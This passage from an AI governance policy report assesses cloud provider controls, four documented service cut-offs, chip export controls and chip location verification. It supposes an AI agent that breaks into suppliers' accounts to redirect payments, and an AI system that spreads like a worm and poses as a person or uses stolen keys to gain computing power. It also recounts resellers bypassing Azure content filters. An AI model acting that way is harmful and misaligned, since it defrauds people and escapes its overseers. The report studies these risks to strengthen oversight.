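Ansari gave each mechanism one of four ratings, based mainly on academic papers and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure, reasoning that its OpenAI service largely repackages OpenAI's, and chose the more cautious rating in doubtful cases.

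| Rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology in use | 15 | Identity checks, request logs, output filters, rate limits, account suspension |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside protected hardware |
| Needs five to ten years of research | 2 | Mathematical proof of which model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request as a regulatory signal |

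A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed with Ansari on five. On the other two, the second rater was one step more cautious. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is weak evidence because it covers only seven mechanisms, and the unweighted kappa was lower, at 0.53.

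Each of the fifteen top ratings means that at least one major provider sells the underlying technology, but doesn't establish that the technology would satisfy a regulator. The evidence for an off switch, for example, includes Anthropic's documented steps for throttling, suspending and terminating customers, which are relevant to an emergency. It also includes OpenAI's page announcing the retirement of old models with advance notice to customers, which is not how anyone would stop a dangerous agent.

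Ansari then assessed the twenty mechanisms against opponents with three levels of capability in four positions: the model's developer, the company deploying it, its user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, and three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a government or similarly capable organisation that runs the model itself, though three offered partial protection.

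Such a deployer can run the model on its own computers, where no provider keeps logs, filters the output or closes the account. Even the partial rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari argues that a deployer must still cross a platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, but a government that wants to use a model for surveillance or hacking may not need commercial customers. Cloud controls therefore mainly affect people who depend on the cloud, including most businesses and many criminals.

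Retraining is another way round these controls. Someone who can alter a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. However, a separate filter, rate limit or account suspension can still work as long as the altered model runs on the provider's platform.

### Four cut-offs

The documented cases show how clouds use these powers in practice. AI was central to only one of them.

| Customer | Time from trigger to cut-off | What the provider cut | AI involved? |
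|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, January 2021 | 4 days after the attack on the US Capitol | All hosting | No |
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | 4 days after EU sanctions | Email and office software | No |
| An Israeli military intelligence unit, 2025 | 50 days after a press investigation | Some storage and AI services | Partly |
| Resellers of Azure AI access, 2024–25 | Unpublished; about 5 months to a lawsuit | Stolen access and a website | Yes |

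Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon cited 98 posts that encouraged violence and said Parler could not moderate such material effectively. It gave notice on 9 January and stopped hosting Parler late the next day. Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller hosting company. Google and Apple had removed the app from their stores within days of Amazon's decision, but the loss of hosting took the whole network offline for about five weeks, including for its harmless users.

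Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and its staff lost access to Outlook and Teams on 22 July. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had applied European sanctions in India although neither Indian nor US law required it. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, by which time Nayara had arranged email from an Indian company, Rediff. The case worried people well outside the oil business, as did the US sanctions on the International Criminal Court, because a company can lose its everyday tools over a foreign legal decision unrelated to how it used them.

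The Israeli case is the most informative about what a cloud provider can see. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and an earlier review by the company had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken them. Microsoft then found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It said it had reviewed its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, not the customer's content. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's services but continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

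Microsoft's records had contained signs of the problem, but the company looked for them only after journalists with inside sources reported it. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data out of Azure within days of the first article. If so, the cut-off enforced Microsoft's policy and made a public point, but it did not take the recordings away from the unit.

The resellers were the only ones of the four whom Microsoft cut off mainly for misusing generative AI. They collected API keys that legitimate customers had accidentally exposed, used them to reach OpenAI's models on Azure, and bypassed the filters. They sold this access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual pictures of celebrities. Microsoft noticed in July 2024 and says it revoked the access and strengthened its safeguards. In December it sued in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a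 website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam as developers of the group's tools.

KYC checks on account holders would not have stopped this, because the account holders were the victims. Unusual use of their keys was the better signal. The case also illustrates substitution, the third factor in the earlier formula. A reseller who loses one stolen key can look for another, so Microsoft had to act against the shared software and website as well.

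### A harmful agent whose developer does nothing

The safety argument for cloud controls rests largely on emergencies. Suppose, for example, that a small company sells an AI agent that pays invoices. The agent's software runs on machines rented from one cloud provider and gets its decisions from a model hosted on another cloud. On Friday evening the agent begins breaking into suppliers' accounts and redirecting payments, and the company doesn't answer its phone.

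The times below are rough estimates of how long the technical step takes once somebody has decided on it.

| Who acts | What they switch off | Time | What else goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud hosting the model | The company's API key | Minutes | Every product that uses the key |
| The cloud renting out the machines | One machine | Minutes | Little, if it is the right machine |
| The same cloud | The whole account | Minutes | The company's website, records and other products |
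| The model's developer | The model itself | Minutes to hours | Every other customer's use of that model |
| An app store | The agent's listing | Hours | Nothing; installed copies keep working |
| A chip vendor | Nothing useful | – | – |

Revoking the API key looks like the best first step. It stops the agent from making new decisions, and the model's host can read recent prompts to check that it has the right customer, unless the contract prevents it from keeping them. If the agent switches automatically to a second model, the cloud running the agent's machine has to isolate it. Disconnecting the machine from the network is better than deleting it, because investigators will want its logs. Revoking the key or disconnecting the machine could leave some legitimate payments half finished.

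The switch itself is rarely what takes the time:

time to stop = time to notice + time to trace the account + time to decide + time to switch off

If the agent steals a payment every two minutes and nobody acts for 60 hours, it will steal 1,800 payments. Cutting the decision time from 60 hours to 6 would prevent 1,620 of those thefts, while cutting the switch-off time from five minutes to one would prevent two. The decision also appears to have been the main delay in the four cases above. Two took four days and one took seven weeks, although in each of them the provider could have disabled the services almost at once.

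Clouds could therefore improve matters cheaply without seeing any more of their customers' data. They could staff an emergency contact all weekend, decide in advance what evidence justifies a temporary suspension, and tell the customer how to restore service. A customer could run an agent in a separate account so that suspending the agent doesn't also interrupt payroll. The main danger is false reports. A competitor or an angry customer could use a quick suspension procedure to take a harmless business offline, so the first suspension should be short and easy to reverse.

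Suppose instead that the developer who won't act is one of the largest AI companies, and the agent runs on the company's own model alongside a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The cloud provider can see a huge block of rented machines but can't tell which ones run the agent. It could cut off the whole company, but that would also take the model away from hospitals, software firms and the tenant in Madrid, and might disable tools people were using to respond to the incident. Since OpenAI relies mainly on three providers and Anthropic on two, one provider acting alone might only slow the service.

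Cutting off such a company entirely makes sense only to stop a harm much worse than a national outage. For lesser harms, the cloud provider is more useful for pressing the developer, which can turn off the agent alone. Contracts could make this more realistic by requiring large developers to show their cloud providers in advance which machines serve which product, without revealing anyone's prompts.

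Egan and Heim raise a third possibility, in which an AI system acts like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power. Identity checks would make it harder for such a system to open an account, since it would have to pose as a real person or company. But the Azure resellers got in with other people's keys, and an AI system that is good at hacking could do the same. Cloud providers would then have to find every copy of the system, and they could do nothing about copies on machines outside their data centres.

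### Clouds with a stake in the developer

The cloud providers that would have to make these decisions often own part of the developer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. Later funding rounds will have changed the percentages, but the developers' cloud providers are still among their shareholders.

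Competition authorities have examined the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers but have not ended them. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that the partnerships gave cloud companies rights such as consultation and a share of revenue, and required developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules. Neither review examined whether Microsoft would switch OpenAI off in an emergency.

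A cloud provider that partly owns a developer has a conflict of interest when deciding whether to suspend it, because suspension would reduce the provider's revenue and damage its investment. If the provider has built the developer's models into its own products, as Microsoft has, it would also be suspending part of its own business. It therefore has a reason to accept the developer's assurances for a few more hours before acting. It might also be tempted to treat an incident at a rival developer as more serious than it is.

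The shares themselves may matter less than they seem to. A cloud provider that invests in a developer may know its systems and managers better than a provider without a stake would, and it has a great deal to lose if a disaster destroys the company or brings harsh regulation. Selling the shares would not remove the conflict of interest, because the provider would still depend on the developer as a customer. CoreWeave got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, so it could hardly have suspended Microsoft's service without endangering itself.

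Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it covers only the very largest users. They also insist that a company running AI in its own data centres should not escape the rules by saying it has no customers. This matters for Google, which would otherwise be checking Gemini on its own behalf. But under their four roles, it is still up to the provider to notice a problem and often to act on it. When a provider has a large financial interest in a developer, it would be safer to send the warning signs to an outside body at the same time as to the provider's own managers, so that someone else can at least see a decision to wait.

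None of the four cut-offs tested this conflict. Parler and Nayara were small customers for Amazon and Microsoft, and the resellers were selling stolen access. The Israeli military was a more valuable customer, and Microsoft cut off only some of its services. No cloud provider is publicly known to have suspended a leading AI developer in which it owns shares.

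## Export controls on AI chips and on rented computing

A chip vendor could do nothing useful about the runaway payment agent in the previous section, because vendors exert their influence earlier, when they decide whom to supply. The US government often makes that decision for AI chips. Its export controls require a licence to send listed goods or services to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles the applications. Since November 2026 the rules have also affected where a chatbot can run, because they now cover computing power that data centres abroad rent out to Chinese companies.

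### How a chip gets its score

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic they can do:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Chips get through more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying by the length makes the results comparable. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

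1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

It performs about half as many 16-bit operations, which gives the same score.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise assemble a restricted amount of computing from small chips that each stay under the limit. These are approximate scores for some of Nvidia's chips:

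| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Direct US exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 5,000 | Case-by-case review |
| H20, made for China | 296 | 2,400 | Below the general limits, but licensed since April 2025 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review |
| B200, from the Blackwell generation | 4,500 | 36,000 | BIS normally refuses |

TPP predicts how well a chip will train models better than it predicts how well the chip will run them. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than doing arithmetic. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but slightly faster memory, so it can run a chatbot well even though it is poorly suited to training a leading model. BIS took account of this in April 2025 by extending the licence requirement to the H20 and other chips with similar memory or connection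 speeds.

A high score only puts the chip on the list. The destination and the buyer's ownership affect whether the seller needs a licence and is likely to get one. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company can't avoid the rules by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the licence requirement also covers buyers whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026.

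TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. US rules still apply to them because the rules cover foreign products made with American technology. Farrell and Newman described this kind of power over a hub, and here the US government has the legal institutions to use it.

### From October 2022 to the H200

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test and added a test of performance relative to chip area. That stopped sales of the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the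 new limits.

BIS also restricted China's ability to have its own chip designs made abroad. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the agency put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on a list of companies that chip factories need a licence to supply.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to extend the system to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. The closest US allies could buy chips fairly freely, arms-embargoed countries were to get almost nothing, and most others each had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until 2027. The rule would also have controlled the export of some unpublished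 model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

US policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, in return for a 25% share.

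Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January, under which BIS reviews applications for such chips individually instead of presuming it will refuse them. A US tariff on chips with the same performance took effect at the same time. According to the Compute Law Blog, the rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 but excludes Blackwell.

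The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, mostly protect American buyers. For instance, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. But one condition covers use after the sale by requiring the Chinese buyer to run know-your-customer checks so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The company tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

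### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could legally rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, the agency began to map how Chinese AI companies were renting chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the renting as a loophole in export controls.

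The new rule came out in mid-November and took effect on the 19th. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia reinstated him a week later. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also came amid worldwide attention to the risk that advanced chips were reaching China.

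The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere abroad, if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau. BIS will decide case by case. If a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million TPP, added up across a single data centre or several linked ones. In terms of H100s:

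12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

With B200s, the data centre would reach it at about 330 chips.

A limit of this size restricts training much more than inference. At 34% of capacity, 760 H100s would take more than 12 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the US reporting threshold discussed in the previous section. But under that section's assumptions for inference (a 100-billion-parameter model and 10% of capacity), the same chips would produce about 380,000 tokens per second, or roughly 33 million answers a day at 1,000 tokens each. A Chinese company could therefore run a fairly popular chatbot from one foreign data centre without anyone needing a licence under the new rule.

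It could also rent similar amounts in several places, as long as the data centres are not linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training a large model needs thousands of chips in constant contact, so it could not be split this way. Inference is easy to split because users' questions are usually unrelated. It is unclear how the rule would treat a chatbot that sends each user to the nearest of several independent sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that Chinese companies may respond by training at home and running inference overseas.

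Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. Shipments already in transit on 19 November can arrive until 21 December. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

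A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Amazon can therefore get chips for its data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but a Brazilian bank that wants its own chips for a Portuguese-language chatbot needs one even if it has no Chinese customers.

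According to SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad. The US government can more easily inspect or shut down a data centre in America than one in Malaysia, though the exception still looks odd for a national security measure.

Suppliers have already gone further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, writes in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that some sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they won't supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese companies. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro can't deliver servers that customers in Southeast Asia had ordered, and that banks have put loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since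 the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A small Chinese start-up that needs 50 chips is well under the limit, but it may now have trouble renting them.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon write some of these restrictions into law. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

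Senator Banks attached the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That version also included two related measures, the Chip Security Act, on tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act, on the machines that make them. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China immediately objected that the three measures threatened global supply chains. In October the two chambers still had separate versions of the defence bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

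On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include all three. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the House's text of the defence bill, dated 8 December. None of its nine divisions is specifically about export controls, so any chip measures must be part of a broader one. On that date the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Faisal describes the terms as they stood four days earlier. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act, so details of the Overwatch Act may have changed too.

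For Blackwell chips, the act would mainly change who can lift the restriction. BIS already refuses such sales to China, but a president can quickly reverse that policy, as happened with the H20 and the H200. Under the act, he would have to wait 18 months or persuade Congress. The act's wording on remote access could also matter in court. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable", and a company that had relied on BIS's 2009 position would have a weaker case against a statute than against an agency that had reversed it.

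### How many chips get through

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so this would equal a little over a million H100s, or more computing than that if many of the chips are newer. According to the Epoch AI figures in the first section, Chinese companies openly owned AI computing equal to about a million H100s at the end of 2025. If the estimate is right, smuggling may have roughly doubled China's supply of AI computing.

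An earlier estimate was lower and much less certain. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates could both be right, because this one covers only 2024 and the other covers everything up to late 2026.

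The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is trade data. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap has an innocent explanation, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The data establish that servers travelled through other countries, but not that they contained restricted chips.

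The prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues value the trade at about $11 billion or more for the year. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is some 220,000 chips, a few of which may have been sold legally. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore come from earlier years or from routes that these statistics don't show, such as re-exports from the United States, which the analysts believe are the largest source. Readers have to rely on the firm's private data for those routes.

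Prosecutors have brought cases over only a small part of the chip smuggling. In the largest US case of 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips by mislabeling them and shipping them through other countries. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly obtaining $390 million worth of servers by lying about who would use them.

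Even Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling takes place. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to the Senate that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He gave no quantity, so his admission doesn't settle which of the estimates is closer. Banks also asked him why Nvidia, which had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill, now supported Banks's new one.

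### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

China can't yet make up the difference with its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated about four times as many, partly because it counted chips assembled from a stock of parts that TSMC had made before the US cut off that supply. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's chips would provide about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He expected Huawei's production to grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

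Such a shortage should show up in inference first, because every additional user needs computing. One sign came in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's chatbot became famous, when the company ran short of servers and stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts for almost three weeks. But OpenAI, which faced no export controls, also had to limit its image generator the next month, so a sudden rush of users explains at least part of DeepSeek's shortage. A better test would compare prices, speed and usage limits at Chinese and American companies over several years, but nobody seems to have published one.

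The quality of Chinese models has suffered less. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap alone doesn't show how well the controls work, since no one knows how large it would be without them. China also had smuggled chips, rented chips, H20s, and stocks bought before each new rule. A laboratory short of computing power can still publish an excellent model by concentrating what it has on a single training run, but it may then struggle to serve the model to many people.

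The argument for the controls is that fewer chips mean fewer AI agents. If computing determines how many agents a country can run, then a country with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many equally efficient agents, however good its best model is. This would matter for the uses BIS names in its rule, such as cyber-espionage and weapons development. Smuggling suggests that the controls do make good chips harder to get, although it is usually presented as proof that they fail. Buyers would not pay middlemen and risk losing a shipment if they could get equally good chips from Huawei. China's effort to make its own chips began before the controls. Beijing set up a large state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules.

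Those who think the controls backfire accept most of this but focus on the longer term. They argue that Huawei always had Beijing's support but lacked customers until 2022, because Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software. The controls made those companies Huawei's customers, and they had to get its chips to work. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Every engineer who adapts a model to Huawei's hardware makes the next model easier to adapt. If Huawei then sells abroad, the US loses leverage over third countries as well. The November rule adds to this risk, since a Malaysian company that can't get Nvidia servers has a new reason to consider Chinese ones.

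The two sides disagree mainly about whether Chinese production is limited by demand or by the ability to manufacture advanced chips and memory. If demand is the limit, substitution will speed up because the controls have created more demand for Chinese chips. Otherwise, the extra demand mostly raises prices and lengthens queues. The evidence so far favours manufacturing as the limit, since Huawei seems able to sell whatever it can make and still can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. The controls on chip-making equipment are therefore more important in the long run than the TPP limits, and the case for the chip controls would weaken quickly if China learned to make those machines itself.

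The repeated reversals may be the worst policy from either point of view. The H20 went from legal to restricted to taxed within five months, which gives Chinese cloud companies good reason to invest in Huawei, even in a year when Washington lets them buy better chips.

### What the controls do to deployed AI

For a deployed chatbot, the controls affect how many people it can serve and where its servers can be. If a Malaysian data centre has to drop a Chinese company as a customer, the chatbot that the company ran there may become slower or more expensive, or move to servers in China. This would affect a student asking about algebra as much as someone planning a cyberattack. The company might even cut off free users first and keep its capacity for government clients.

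BIS can't allow some uses of a chip and block others because it controls hardware, and the same H100 can run a tutoring service or a hacking agent. Its one attempt to do so, the exemption for recommender systems, will be hard to enforce. A data centre normally can't see what its customers run on rented machines, and monitoring network traffic won't help much because a recommender and a chatbot both answer a constant stream of small requests. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 chips to rank videos and use some of them for a language model at night, and the data centre would have to trust the company or inspect what it was running.

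The rule also depends on who rents the computing, regardless of which model they run. A Chinese company needs a licensed data centre to serve its own model on a large scale abroad, but a French company can rent as many chips as it likes to run the same model if the developer has published the weights. Export controls may therefore reduce Chinese companies' share of the AI-serving business much more than they reduce the use of Chinese AI.

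## Checking where chips are and disabling them remotely

An export licence names a chip's buyer and destination, but it can't stop the buyer from sending the chip on to China. Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is in the country where its seller or owner says it is. It would help BIS, the US export control agency, find smuggled chips. Disabling a chip remotely would require a separate capability, which Nvidia says its chips do not have.

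### Timing a reply from the chip

The leading technical method measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number as a challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is different each time. The round-trip time then limits how far away the chip can be:

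distance ≤ speed of light in fibre × time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, and dividing by two allows for the return journey. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds (ms):

200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 ms to reply. A 2 ms reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. It doesn't prove the chip is in Singapore, because the data centres in Johor, Malaysia, are just across the strait.

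A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. A chip that replies after 30 ms might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a congested network. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest time, and several landmarks can narrow down the chip's location, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

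Estimates of the method's accuracy range from about 20 miles to the size of a country. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for making such checks compulsory, gives about 50 miles (80 km). Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says only that the method can identify the right country, which is enough for most export rules.

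An accuracy of 32 km requires very precise timing, since light covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier research that found a delay of about 5 ms at the edge of the network, where machines connect to the wider internet. Uncorrected, that delay alone would add 500 km. Cables also rarely follow a straight line, and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

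*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the method with public landmarks. It measured response times between the landmarks and a rented cloud machine, then checked whether they fit the machine's true location and 11 false ones around the world. The test accepted the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. It also detected that one of the 169 landmarks that responded had the wrong location on record, because its reply was impossibly fast. This is a good result for telling continents apart, but the two false locations that were not ruled out would be a problem if either were in China.

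### How a smuggler could fool the check

Dorsey argues that an attacker can only add delay, which makes the chip's possible area larger and looks suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that a smuggler could also shorten the response time with private fibre and other fast connections. Both claims can be true if they refer to different versions of the test. A distance limit based only on the speed of light is safe, because no connection can be faster. Microwave links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious limit for a 2 ms reply would be 300 km. But a system that subtracts the usual network delay to get a more precise location has to assume that the smuggler's connection is no faster than usual.

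All versions of the test also assume that the chip's key never leaves the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer the landmark while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this possible for someone with physical access to the chip. They propose to identify each chip by its distinctive hardware characteristics, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A real system would have to distinguish among hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends better physical protection of the key, which would require new chips.

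An attacker who took over a landmark could make up the times. The check also doesn't work until someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect a theft from a warehouse or a shipment diverted at sea. It can only show later that the chip never checked in.

A missing reply is therefore often the best evidence the system can provide, but it is ambiguous because a chip may also be broken, in storage or on a network with no internet connection, so someone has to visit the site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, which alleges that they set up non-working copies of servers they had already smuggled to China, complete with serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Asking the machines to sign a challenge would have made the inspector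 harder to fool.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This needs no landmarks, and a company whose chips are in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. But it needs a register of who owns each chip, which the US government doesn't have.

The delay-based system looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the landmark estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million is only about what smugglers' customers would pay for 31 eight-chip servers at the prices in the previous section.

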